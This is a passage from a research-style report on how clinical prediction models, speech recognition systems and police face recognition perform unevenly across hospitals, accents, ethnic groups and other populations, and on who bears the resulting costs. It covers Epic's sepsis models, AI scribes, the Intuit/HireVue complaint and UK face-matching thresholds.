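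Patel and colleagues combined the published AUCs for version 1 and got 0.65, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.61 to 0.70, entirely below Epic's range. Nine of the eleven results came from the one hospital network and the other two from Michigan, so the average covers a narrow range of hospitals. It excludes the Houston study, which did not report an AUC. Almost all of the variation between results (99.7%) reflected real differences between sites or studies rather than chance, so the average is of little use for predicting accuracy at any particular hospital.

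Epic's Deterioration Index, which predicts which patients will die or need intensive care, did better in the same meta-analysis. Its pooled AUC was 0.79, against 0.80 in Epic's own tests. It may help that hospitals record deaths and transfers more consistently than sepsis. Even so, its AUC for individual groups ranged from 0.63, among 500 patients with COVID-19, to 0.85. Epic's index for predicting death within a year lost more accuracy, with a pooled AUC of 0.76 compared with 0.89 in Epic's tests.

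### Version 2 in four health systems

Epic released version 2 in 2022. It replaced the fixed formula with an ensemble of decision trees, adopted Sepsis-3, a standard clinical definition of sepsis, and let each hospital train the model on its own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

These counts come from *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), which tested version 2 on 227,091 encounters in four health systems that had each first trained it locally. To compare the systems fairly, the researchers set each one's cut-off so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

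| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | AUC | Cut-off needed to catch 60% | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Alerts per case found within 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 35 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 26 |
| Emory (Atlanta) | 3.7% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 22 |
| MetroHealth (Cleveland) | 2.2% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 21 |

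Version 2 did better than version 1 on every measure at every site. It also stayed much more accurate when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis, with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.90. Michigan, where the 2021 study had caused so much concern, again had the lowest AUC of the four sites. MetroHealth, a safety-net hospital that treats many patients with little or no insurance, had the highest.

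Cut-off scores of 37 at Emory and 14 at Michigan each caught 60% of sepsis cases, so a hospital that borrowed another's cut-off could miss far more patients than it expected. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour of care until a blood count is available, so the 60% figure excludes patients whose sepsis began in that period. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. If they count as missed, the cut-off there caught only about 42% of cases.

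False alarms remained common. Staff would have to evaluate or silence 21 to 35 alerts for every case of sepsis that began within 12 hours. Over the whole hospital stay, the figure was 4 to 8, which is more manageable if the alert only puts a patient on a watch list. Wong and colleagues suggest muting repeat alerts for eight hours, which would reduce the number of alerts but not make them more accurate.

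Muting can also do harm. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested version 2 on 31,951 hospital stays at three Tufts hospitals near Boston. The AUC was 0.86, with six false alarms for every correct one, when they used each patient's highest score, as most studies do. It fell to 0.62, with 24 false alarms for every correct one, when they assessed the scores hour by hour, as staff receive them. With muting it fell again, to 0.53, probably because an early false alarm silences the later alert that would have come just before the sepsis.

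Wong and colleagues also compared patients by age, sex, race and ethnicity. Accuracy mostly followed how common sepsis was in each group, and they found no group with markedly better or worse accuracy than this would suggest. Dutta and colleagues found an AUC of 0.92 for Black patients and 0.88 for White patients, who had more sepsis. These results are reassuring about race, but the Sepsis-3 definition, as both studies applied it, counts a patient only if clinicians ordered cultures and antibiotics. If clinicians overlook sepsis more often in one group, the studies don't count those cases or the model's failure to flag them.

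Age made a larger difference. At Tufts, the model wrongly flagged about 32% of patients over 69 who did not have sepsis, compared with 9% of those aged 34 to 69 and under 1% of younger adults. Patients over 69 accounted for a quarter of the stays but about three-fifths of the false alarms. The model caught only 35% of sepsis cases in the youngest group, compared with 67% in the oldest, although the youngest group had just 54 cases. Using one cut-off for all ages therefore led to more unnecessary checks for older patients and a larger share of cases missed among younger ones.

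### Local training and its price

At Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the north-eastern US, version 2 performed at least as well as its developer reported. Dutta and colleagues trained it on about 250,000 of the group's own encounters from early 2023, then ran it for five and a half months in 2024 without showing clinicians the scores. The AUC was 0.89, compared with 0.84 to 0.88 in Epic's tests. At a sensitivity of 60%, 20% of flagged patients had sepsis, which was at the top of Epic's range. The AUC was similar in the group's academic, community and small rural hospitals.

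This result makes sense because the hospitals tested the model with the same definition of sepsis that Epic had used, and because the model had already been trained on data from their own patients. The test population was therefore hardly new. Local training avoids the distribution shift by moving part of the model's development into the hospital.

It is still unclear how much accuracy local training adds. Version 2 also differs from version 1 in its method, inputs and definition of sepsis, and Wong and colleagues could not isolate the effect of local training because all four health systems in their study had trained version 2 locally. Tufts had not trained it locally, and its AUC of 0.86 per stay was within the range of those four systems, but its patients were different, so the comparison is loose. A hospital deciding whether to pay for local training would want the standard and local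 versions tested on the same patients, and none of these studies did that.

The work is considerable. At Mass General Brigham, Epic specified the model's structure, inputs and settings. The hospital group matched each input to its own records, trained the model, wrote the queries that identify sepsis, checked a sample of patient records by hand and ran the silent test. After that, a hospital still has to choose a cut-off and decide who responds to the alerts. Patel and colleagues advise hospitals to budget for a full local validation and continued monitoring. This is probably prudent, as they suggest, but it also means the buyer pays to find out whether the product works.

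Small hospitals are likely to find this hardest. Epic recommends training version 2 on at least 35,000 encounters, according to Patel and colleagues. Mass General Brigham's two critical access hospitals (the US category for small, mostly rural hospitals) had a combined 11,215 encounters during the test. At that rate, one hospital of this size would need nearly three years of records to reach 35,000 encounters, and only about 320 of them would involve sepsis. These two hospitals could rely on a model trained mostly on their larger partners' patients. An independent hospital of the same size would have to use the standard version or find partners of its own.

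There is little direct evidence on which hospitals can afford local validation. Wong and colleagues, citing work by Nong and colleagues on US hospitals, write that health systems commonly adopt sepsis tools without validating them internally. The validations described here do not report what the work cost, and they all come from health systems with university researchers. There is therefore especially little evidence about how well models perform in the hospitals least able to test them.

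### Opioids, neck fractures and skin tone

Retraining made a clearer difference to a model that predicts prolonged opioid use after surgery. In *Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility*, Naderalvojoud, Curtin and colleagues (2025) tested a model developed on Stanford patients using data from 397,150 Veterans Health Administration patients. The outcome, a new opioid prescription three to six months after the operation, occurred in 15% of the Stanford test patients and 34% of the veterans. The AUC fell from 0.74 to 0.70, and retraining on veterans' data raised it to 0.82.

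The model had performed about equally well for different groups at Stanford, but this parity did not fully transfer to veterans, much as Yang and colleagues found with chest X-rays. Some of the new gaps were tiny. The AUC was 0.68 for Hispanic veterans and 0.70 for others, a difference that is statistically significant mainly because the sample is so large. The gap between veterans who had taken opioids in the year before surgery (0.63) and those who had not (0.68) matters more because the first group was at the highest risk.

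For patients in general, the model was more useful than treating everyone as high-risk only if doctors intended to act at a predicted risk of about 20% or more. For veterans with earlier opioid use, the highest-risk group, the threshold was about 50%. A doctor who wanted to offer these veterans support at a lower predicted risk would have done as well by offering it to all of them. Retraining on more local data improved average performance and increased the benefit above this threshold, but it did not lower the threshold or close the gap in AUC between the two groups.

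In older trauma patients, the specificity of a radiology model that detects neck fractures on CT scans fell from 94% to 70%. The systematic review *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* rates the study, by Harper and colleagues, at high risk of selection bias. The study tested the model on only 50 patients with a fracture and 50 without. The model correctly classified 35 of the 50 without a fracture, so its true specificity could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to 81%, which is still well below 94%. The test cannot show whether age caused the drop, because the hospital and the scans also changed.

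The model's sensitivity held up, at 86%, but a patient counted as correctly identified if the model flagged any fractured vertebra. *SpineMAE*, which proposes a rival method, reports that the model's sensitivity on the new patients was only 58% when measured per vertebra. A radiologist who trusted the model to locate the injury would have been misled more often than the 86% figure suggests.

The same review describes a commercial prostate MRI tool whose performance changed little in new hospitals. Its AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.91, its sensitivity from 96% to 95%, and its specificity from 68% to 67%. The review attributes this to training on scans from several centres, which would have exposed the tool to more kinds of scanner and patient. That explanation is reasonable but not demonstrated, since the review covers only six studies. If training on more varied scans does help, the developer would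 be the one to do that work.

The clearest figures on skin tone come from a study by Benčević and colleagues of a model that outlines skin lesions in photographs. *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (Fahad, Sadib and colleagues, 2026) reports the model's Dice scores. The Dice score is twice the area shared by the model's outline and the correct one, divided by the sum of the two areas, so a perfect match scores 1. The model scored 0.904 on light skin, 0.878 on medium skin and 0.744 on dark skin. A poor outline could lead a later step to misjudge a lesion's size or border, but the study did not follow anyone to a diagnosis, so it does not show whether poor outlines led to missed cancers.

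### Who paid, and whether anyone measured the harm

Of the systems described here, only the sepsis model was in routine use when it was tested, so it is the only one that certainly imposed an ongoing cost on hospital staff. The table separates costs that someone actually bore from those that would follow if a hospital used the system.

| Case | Costs already borne | Costs that would follow in use | Harm to patients |
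|---|---|---|---|
| Epic Sepsis Model, version 1 | Hospitals: staff time on false alarms. Researchers: independent testing | Patients: late treatment, unnecessary tests and antibiotics | Inferred |
| Epic Sepsis Model, version 2 | Epic: redesign. Hospitals: local training, testing and alerts | Hospitals: repeated testing and retraining | Inferred |
| Prolonged opioid use | Researchers: testing and retraining | Veterans' health system: retraining. Patients: support withheld or misdirected | Inferred |
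| Neck fractures | Researchers: testing | Hospitals: radiologists' time. Patients: delays and further scans | Inferred |
| Skin lesions | Researchers: testing | Patients with dark skin: repeat visits or late diagnosis | Inferred |

Checking false alarms can take a lot of staff time. At the cut-off used in the 2021 Michigan study, about 6,100 patient stays over ten and a half months would have had a false alarm. If a nurse spent ten minutes on each, that would take roughly 1,000 hours. Epic presumably spent a good deal on version 2, but there is no sign in these studies that it reimbursed hospitals for checking false alarms or testing version 1.

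Harm to patients is much harder to establish. Doctors at Michigan may have recognised many of the 1,709 cases that version 1 missed, so the number of missed cases is not the number of injuries. A missing alert does harm only if staff would have acted sooner with one, or if they became less vigilant because there was none. Dutta and colleagues cite research associating each hour's delay in treatment with a 4% increase in mortality, which makes such harm plausible. But neither the four-system study nor the Houston study measured whether patients fared worse, and clinicians at Mass General Brigham and Tufts could not see the scores, so the scores could not have affected care there.

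The only study of deaths that Dutta and colleagues found for the Epic model reported an improvement. After a hospital system introduced an alert based on version 1, the odds that a patient with sepsis would die in hospital fell by 44%. Dutta and colleagues doubt that the alert caused the whole decline. The study identified sepsis from billing codes, and a hospital that pays more attention to sepsis will diagnose more mild cases, which lowers the death rate even if no additional patient survives.

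## Speech recognition across accents, dialects and recording conditions

It is hard to know whether a missed sepsis alert harmed anyone, but it is fairly easy to know whether speech recognition software got a word wrong. Researchers compare its text with a careful human transcript. The standard measure, the *word error rate* (WER), adds up the substituted words (S), missing words (D) and extra words (I), then divides by the number of words in the human transcript (N):

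WER = (S + D + I) / N

If a patient says "I have not taken the tablets since Monday" and the software writes "now" instead of "not", it gets one of eight words wrong, a word error rate of 12.5%. Dropping "the" would give the same rate, but only the first error could hurt the patient. Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Word Error Rate*, add that a rate of 9% can mean scattered slips or one whole sentence missing from an otherwise correct message.

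Many recognisers can also write phrases that nobody spoke. An encoder converts the sound into numbers, and a decoder writes the text piece by piece, choosing each piece to fit both the sound and the words already written. This helps when a speaker mumbles, because the most likely word is often right. But when the sound is unclear, the decoder may write text that fits the earlier words but not the recording. In one test, someone with an Indian accent said "perhaps you should just grow sea monkeys", and OpenAI's Whisper wrote "perhaps we should just go and see what happens". The invented sentence reads better than the real one, so a reader without the recording has no reason to doubt it.

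Unequal error rates in speech recognition are well documented. In 2020, Koenecke and colleagues tested five commercial systems and found that the word error rate was about twice as high for Black speakers as for white speakers. The gap remained when the speakers said identical phrases. All five systems predate the current generation, which often uses a large language model as the decoder. Those language models learned mostly from standard written English, so they might widen the gap.

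### Nine models on 43,000 recordings

*Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) tested that expectation on nine models: one with no language model, three sizes of Whisper, and five with a large language model as the decoder. It used about 43,000 short English recordings and compared speakers by ethnicity, accent, gender, age and first language. About 26,500 of the recordings came from Fair-Speech, a collection in which people in the United States read the same set of sentences aloud, so differences in vocabulary cannot explain differences in error. The rest came from Common Voice, where volunteers state their own accents.

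Black speakers had the highest error rate in all nine models, five of which are shown in the table. Each ratio is the error rate of the worst-served group divided by that of the best-served group, which is not always the white or American group.

| Model | White speakers | Black speakers | Ratio across seven ethnic groups | Indian accent | Ratio across six accents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec2-large (no language model) | 26.3% | 41.6% | 1.58 | 25.2% | 2.13 |
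| Whisper-small | 10.5% | 18.6% | 4.04 | 17.6% | 3.23 |
| Whisper-large-v3 | 9.4% | 10.2% | 3.13 | 19.0% | 5.34 |
| Granite-Speech-8B | 7.6% | 12.1% | 2.28 | 12.9% | 3.74 |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 2.8% | 8.5% | 3.03 | 7.8% | 1.82 |

Wav2Vec2 is a clear case of an out-of-distribution failure, because its training data are public. It was trained on 960 hours of audiobooks and gets 1.8% of words wrong on other audiobooks, but 32% on Fair-Speech, which people recorded on phones. The cause of the racial gap is less certain. Pronunciation, microphones, background noise and the mix of voices in the training data could all contribute, and Ginjala and colleagues could not separate the effect of a model's design from that of its data. They did find that language-model decoders don't necessarily make the gap worse, since Granite, which has one, had a lower error ratio across ethnic groups than any version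 of Whisper.

Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had the lowest error rate for Black speakers, at 8.5%. That was still three times its rate for white speakers, the second-highest ratio among the nine models, because it made so few errors on white speakers. The absolute error rate determines how much correcting a speaker has to do. Suppose someone dictates 1,000 words and needs five seconds to fix each error. With Qwen, a Black speaker would spend about 7 minutes on corrections and a white speaker a little over 2. With Wav2Vec2, which has a much smaller ratio, they would spend about 35 and 22 minutes.

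The ratio describes how the remaining work is divided. If both groups dictate the same amount, Black speakers bear 75% of the errors with Qwen and 61% with Wav2Vec2, calculated as in the hospital example. Developers may find errors easier to ignore when they fall mainly on one group, since most customers have little to complain about. But a buyer who chose a model by the ratio alone could make everyone worse off. Ginjala and colleagues recommend Granite where fairness between ethnic groups is the priority, although it made more errors than Qwen for all seven groups.

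Larger models were not always more accurate. Whisper-large-v3 had an error rate of 19.0% on Indian accents, against 17.6% for Whisper-small and 13.2% for Whisper-medium. The large model substituted fewer wrong words than the small one, but it also inserted extra words, which made up half its errors on Indian accents and were rare on American and Canadian accents. Of the 495 extra words, 43% came from loops in which the model repeated a phrase, and about 9% were invented content that changed the meaning. One loop can add dozens of words, so a few of the 511 recordings may account for much of the increase in errors.

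Differences by gender and age varied with the dataset and the model. Men had clearly higher error rates than women on Fair-Speech but almost the same rates on Common Voice. On Fair-Speech, speakers aged 46 to 65 had the highest error rates of any age group with the medium and large Whisper models, but the lowest with both Qwen models.

### When the recording is poor

Ginjala and colleagues then degraded the recordings with noise, echo, inserted silence or masking (deleting stretches of sound), each at three levels. With 30% of the sound masked, the gaps between ethnic groups shrank by 21% to 64% in every model, because the models now transcribed every group badly. Qwen's overall error rate on Fair-Speech rose from 4.7% to 33.9%, and Whisper-small's from 11.5% to 57.8%.

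Silence had the opposite effect on Whisper-small. When the researchers inserted a pause equal to a quarter of the recording's length, the ratio of error rates between the worst-served and best-served accents rose from 3.23 to 15.0. Errors on African accents more than quadrupled, while errors on Canadian accents barely changed. With longer pauses, the effect almost disappeared. Ginjala and colleagues suggest that a short silence may trigger runaway loops for some accents. That is plausible, but one extreme result from a small model is weak evidence of what a pause will do in a real call. Qwen's results are more worrying for a buyer. It was the most even model across accents on clean recordings, but it became less even in moderate noise. Its error rate on Indian accents rose from 7.8% to 11.3%, while its rate on Canadian accents fell slightly.

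Mansoor and colleagues tested eleven dictation systems, most of them commercial services, on recordings of one person reading messages aloud, some of them in a whisper. They streamed the recordings to each system in real time, as a microphone would. On normal speech in a quiet room, Zoom's latest service had an error rate of 7.4% and OpenAI's had 7.3%. On whispers, the rates rose to 34.7% and 8.8%. Most of Zoom's errors were missing words. The pattern also appeared in a second test with 107 speakers, where four of the systems left out 7% to 31% of whispered words and six others left out under 2%.

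The same study found that errors can originate outside the model. Whisper's error rate on whispered speech was 10.1% when it received all the audio, but 51.4% when a filter first removed anything it classified as silence. The company that builds the app usually chooses that filter. A user sees only a missing sentence and can't tell whether to blame the model's developer, the app or their own voice.

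### Second-language, hesitant and deaf speakers

An acceptable overall error rate can hide serious problems for people speaking a second language. Husain, Pandey and Singh (2026), in *Beyond WER*, examined a model that their language-learning company had used for English learners in India, Indonesia and Latin America. Its word error rate was 13% to 21%, but it correctly transcribed only 53% to 55% of the names of people, places and things. It also left out more than 95% of the "ums" and "uhs", which learners may need to see to judge their fluency.

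The company trained a different model on 10,000 recordings from each region. The word error rate fell to between 6% and 10%, and the share of names transcribed correctly rose to between 80% and 85%. The company already had suitable recordings from its own users, and computing was a minor expense because training took about six hours per region on a single graphics processor. The figures are approximate, since an automatic system supplied most of the correct transcripts and a person checked only a sample. Still, a developer with access to its users' speech seems well placed to repair this kind of gap.

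In other results, systems made fewer errors for people speaking a second language or with an unfamiliar accent. Ginjala and colleagues found that on Fair-Speech, Whisper-large-v3 had an error rate of 8.2% for people whose first language was English and 3.8% for those whose first language was Mandarin. The demographic makeup of the groups probably explains the gap, since the native English speakers were disproportionately Black or Native American. Jin, Srirag and Joshi (2026) found in *PAREDA* that two of three systems transcribed an Indian researcher more accurately than an Australian one. The comparison had only one speaker per accent, so the difference may only reflect how those two people speak.

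In *Investigating the effect of spontaneous speech features on by-speaker automatic speech recognition*, Wormald and Harrington (2026) tested a version of Whisper on relaxed conversation from 13 young men in Bradford and Leicester. The average error rate was 9.9%, but individual rates ranged from 3% to 32%. The three highest were all for men of Anglo rather than Punjabi background. Hesitation alone did not explain the differences. The man who hesitated most still had a transcript of average accuracy, because the model correctly transcribed 93% of "ums" and "uhs", but it got only 30% to 56% of interrupted or repeated words right.

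Wormald and Harrington attribute the worst result, one man's, to broken-off words, fast speech and loose articulation, and consider it close to the limit of what anyone could reasonably expect of the software. They attribute another man's error rate of 14% or more to his West Yorkshire accent. The first man may be a hard case, like the small liver tumours, while more recordings from West Yorkshire might help the second. An average error rate for "British speakers" would hide this difference.

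The gap appears much larger for deaf speakers. The American Civil Liberties Union's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025) cites a study by Zhao and colleagues in which several systems got about half the words wrong for deaf and hard-of-hearing people, roughly ten times their usual error rate. A transcript with that many errors is useless unless someone who understood the speaker rewrites it.

### Medical notes

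Clinics increasingly use AI scribes, which record a consultation, transcribe it and draft the medical note. *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation* (2026) cites a study that found an average of 13.9 transcript errors per note, of which 19.5% carried over into the draft, leaving two to three errors in each draft on average. The important errors are often small. *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition*, a review of research on clinical use, lists persistent errors in drug names, measurements, negation, and distinguishing left from right.

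Clinicians do much of the work of correcting notes drafted by AI scribes. In *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, several linked errors to accents or unclear audio. They also described drafts that attributed one person's words or history to another, including one that recorded a spouse's transplant as the patient's own. Checking for these errors takes up some of the time the scribe was supposed to save. If the clinician misses an error, the patient bears the risk, and *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* (2026) warns that errors are easy to miss when one doctor has too many patients.

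Little is known about whether patients with unfamiliar accents end up with worse notes. According to *Beyond Time Saved*, most published evaluations of AI scribes involve English-speaking patients in straightforward visits. An interpreter adds another source of error, and *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* found that scribes copied interpreters' mistakes into the notes of simulated English–Spanish visits. None of this work traces an injury to a misrecognised word, so the harm to patients is inferred, as it was with sepsis alerts.

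### Job interviews and the complaint against Intuit and HireVue

The ACLU's complaint concerns D.K., a deaf Pawnee woman who worked seasonally for the financial software company Intuit. It alleges that Intuit denied her a promotion in 2024 after a video interview on a HireVue platform that can transcribe answers and score the text. D.K. had asked for human captioning but, according to the complaint, did not get it. The feedback after her rejection criticised her communication and advised her to "practice active listening".

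The complaint does not quote HireVue's transcript of her interview, and its claim that the transcript was probably inaccurate is based on research. Both companies deny the allegations, and HireVue maintains that Intuit used no AI-backed assessment in this hiring process, according to *AI Screening Systems Face Fresh Scrutiny*, an analysis by the employment law firm Fisher Phillips. If HireVue is right, a transcription error could not have lowered an automated score, though the allegations about captions and subtitles would remain.

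The complaint is more specific about an earlier episode. Intuit used software to check how closely its telephone staff followed their scripts. According to the complaint, D.K. followed hers, but the software failed to recognise some of her words and reported that she had departed from it. Her supervisors told her they could do nothing to measure her more accurately, and Intuit moved her from calls to text chat, although customers had rated her well. If this is accurate, the error lowered the employee's score and narrowed her job, while the employer kept using the software.

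The ACLU filed the complaint in March 2025 with Colorado's civil rights agency and the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). No outcome is public. Public Justice's case page, *D.K. v. Intuit/Hirevue*, lists none, and HRExaminer's *What's Up with AI and HR Tech Litigation?* notes that outsiders can see little of the agencies' process. The federal route also became harder in September 2025, when the EEOC told its offices to close investigations of *disparate impact* within the month (Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation*, 2026). Disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice disadvantages a protected group. The EEOC closed charges that rested only on that theory, leaving those workers free to sue on their own. D.K.'s complaint also alleges a failure to accommodate her disability, so the order may not have ended her case.

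HireVue agreed to pay $3.75 million in a separate case about biometric privacy. People in Illinois who had completed one of its video interviews since 2017 could claim about $150 each, according to Open Class Actions' *HireVue $3.75M BIPA Settlement* (2026). Applicants could claim whether or not the software had understood their speech.

There is also evidence that transcription errors do not always affect interview scores. *Automated Speech Recognition Bias in Personnel Selection* (Hickman, Langer and colleagues, 2025) used two sets of mock interviews, with 1,014 and 414 people. Commercial transcription services were less accurate for some groups in nearly every comparison by first language, race and sex, but the errors caused no meaningful bias in the scores from models trained on the transcripts. One likely reason is that a score draws on many words, so a few wrong ones make little difference.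 That would be less reassuring for a deaf applicant if half the words were wrong, and the comparisons did not cover deafness.

Automated interviews can help applicants on average. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports an experiment with 70,000 applicants in which interviews led by an AI voice agent produced 12% more job offers than interviews led by human recruiters. Human recruiters still made the hiring decisions, which may have protected some applicants from recognition errors. A small group of applicants could be worse off despite the average gain.

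### Police transcripts and telephone services

A plausible error is especially dangerous in a police interview, where the exact wording can matter. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (Harrington, Wormald and Buckley, 2026) examined the errors in the transcripts of the 13 men from Bradford and Leicester. Most of the wrong words sounded like the right ones, and most changed the meaning. An officer or a jury reading such a transcript might not think to check it against the recording.

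The usual quality thresholds offer limited protection. According to *The AI Act in a law enforcement context*, Microsoft describes an error rate of 5% to 10% as good and ready to use, and one study found that correcting a transcript with a 30% error rate is no faster than typing it from scratch. The software in the Bradford and Leicester study had an average error rate of 9.9%, so it would count as ready to use. But correcting the transcript of the man with a 32% error rate would save the police no time, and if they skipped the corrections, he would bear the risk of a false record. Few tests use real investigative interviews, and neither of these works followed a faulty transcript through to a charge or verdict.

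There is even less evidence on telephone services. *Voice Agents* (2026), a survey of voice conversation systems, finds documented gaps in recognition between groups but little research that follows users over time or looks at overlapping characteristics, such as age and accent together. It is therefore unclear how often callers to a bank or benefits office hang up because the software can't recognize their speech, or whether they eventually reach a person.

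### Losses that leave no record

Users bear some of the burden of recognition failures by changing how they speak. *Lost in Transcription* (Kadoma, Shrivastava and Naaman, 2026) cites research by Cunningham and colleagues in which African American users adjusted their natural speech to make voice assistants work, which those researchers call "invisible labor". Another study it cites found that older Black users did the same to get health information from a Google Home speaker. In a third, recognition errors made Black participants more self-conscious than white participants and lowered their self-esteem. The studies do not estimate how many hours users spend adjusting their speech.

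Subtitle errors can also lower viewers' opinions of a speaker. Kadoma and colleagues showed 207 people short talks with either accurate subtitles or subtitles containing many errors. The faulty subtitles came from Google Meet, the least accurate of the seven services they tried. Viewers who saw them rated the speakers about half a point lower on a five-point scale for clarity and knowledge. The researchers used AI-generated voices to give the same speakers American or Indian accents, and ratings fell by about the same amount for both. Accent could still matter indirectly, because a speaker whose accent causes more subtitle errors will be rated lower more often.

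Nobody routinely records most of these losses. A word error rate counts errors but not the time spent fixing them, and computing it requires a correct transcript, which a clinic or call centre seldom has. A call log may show that someone hung up but not that they had repeated their address four times. Corrections to a medical note may look like ordinary editing, and a rejected applicant rarely sees the interview transcript. Without such records, developers have little reason to expect a claim, and regulators, who seldom recall speech software, have little evidence to justify a recall.

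## Face recognition and pedestrian detection

People who dictate a message can usually see when the software gets a word wrong. Someone who resembles a suspect may not know that police have run a face recognition search until officers arrive, and a pedestrian can't tell whether an approaching car has detected them. Neither bought the system, so neither can switch to a better one.

### How a face search works

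A police search starts with a *probe*, an image of someone officers want to identify. In the UK, probes typically come from CCTV, phones, dashcams, video doorbells or social media, according to the Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet*. The software converts the face into a list of numbers, compares that list with the lists for photographs in a database and gives each comparison a similarity score. It then returns the highest-scoring photographs as candidates for an officer to check.

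The *match threshold* is the lowest score that counts as a possible match. Raising it reduces false matches, but the software then misses more people who are in the database. With no threshold, the software returns the most similar faces even when the right person isn't in the database, in which case every candidate is wrong. Police have traditionally searched this way and relied on officers to rule people out. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), a guide to tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, also warns that scores are not probabilities, so a score of 0.8 doesn't mean a match is 80% likely.

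Tiny error rates grow quickly in a large database. If two photographs of different people have a probability *f* of scoring above the threshold, a search of *N* photographs for someone who isn't there returns at least one false match with probability

1 − (1 − f)^N

which is close to N · f when the result is small. NIST gives the example of a database of 20,000 women and 80,000 men, where *f* is 1 in 100,000 between women, 1 in 10 million between men and zero between the sexes. A search for an absent woman then produces a false match about 18% of the time, compared with 0.8% for an absent man, although women make up only a fifth of the database. The formula doesn't fit every product, because some algorithms don't compare the probe with each photograph separately.

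### The algorithm behind the UK police database

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of the Cognitec algorithm that British police use to search the Police National Database. The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers, mostly from acting agencies, and about 180,000 custody photographs divided equally between Asian, Black and White men and women. When the database being searched contained a photograph of the volunteer and no minimum similarity score was set, the algorithm ranked that photograph first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches.

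The NPL then searched for each volunteer with their own photograph removed from the database, so any match had to be false. The table shows how often the algorithm found the right person when they were in the database, and how often it returned a false match when they were not.

| Threshold | Right person found | False match, all | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
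| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At 0.80, the rate was more than a hundred times higher for Black volunteers than for White ones. The exact ratio is unreliable because the White figure seems to rest on a single false match, but the difference is far too large to be chance. The average for Black volunteers also combines very different rates for women (9.9%) and men (0.4%).

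A strict threshold removes the false matches, but the algorithm still misses people in some groups more often than in others. At a threshold of 0.90, it found 98% of Asian volunteers, 91% of White volunteers and 87% of Black volunteers. In a criminal investigation, a miss may benefit the person police are looking for, while victims and the public bear the harm.

False matches harm people whose photographs are in the database, and these people usually belong to the same group as the person in the probe image. The NPL estimated each group's share of false matches if police searched for groups in proportion to arrests in England and Wales. At a threshold of 0.70, Asian men would make up 27% of the false top candidates, compared with about 7% of arrests in the figures it used. Black women would make up 9%, compared with 1% of arrests, and White men 29%, compared with 69%. The NPL adds that the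 mix of people police search for can affect these shares more than the algorithm's bias does.

The real database is also about a hundred times larger than the test database, with more than 19 million custody photographs, so a threshold that looked safe in the test may not be safe in use. If false matches rose in line with the formula above, the 0.2% rate at a threshold of 0.85 would become about 19%. This is a rough estimate, because the algorithm may not follow the formula and the real database has a different mix of people.

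### How the police responded

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 from an earlier NPL review. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. The council reversed the decision the next month, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%.

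That is a much steeper fall than the NPL's figures for correct matches suggest. On the volunteers' photographs, even a threshold of 0.90 lost only about 8% of correct matches. Either many of the lost leads were false, or genuine matches score much lower on real police images than on the test photographs. The published figures don't show which. The police and the Home Office have refused to disclose the threshold now in use.

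The police chose the threshold, so Cognitec can fairly argue that it isn't responsible for all the false matches. The software was also out of date. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* notes that version 5.5 dates from 2020 and that Cognitec has updated it several times since. The Home Office bought a replacement algorithm, which it expected to introduce in 2026 and described as having "no statistically significant bias". This assurance is weaker than it sounds, because the old algorithm's false matches also showed no statistically significant bias at a threshold of 0.85, where there were too few of them to compare.

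Outsiders had little chance to intervene. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data regulator, was in regular contact with the Home Office and police but learned of the problem only in late 2025, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). The people in the database knew even less, so they had no basis for a complaint.

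The police inspectorate for England and Wales reported on these searches in November 2026. According to *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face comparison software, the inspectorate counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% of them returned at least one possible match. The number of correct matches is unknown. Inspectors found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. They also found that some investigators didn't know a match was a lead that needed further enquiries, and that police had kept custody photographs they should have deleted, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). Some people therefore risked a false match only because police had kept their photographs.

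The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) sets out the government's plans for a statutory framework and an independent body with powers to enforce standards. Parliament has not yet passed a law to create them.

### Whether better algorithms solve the problem

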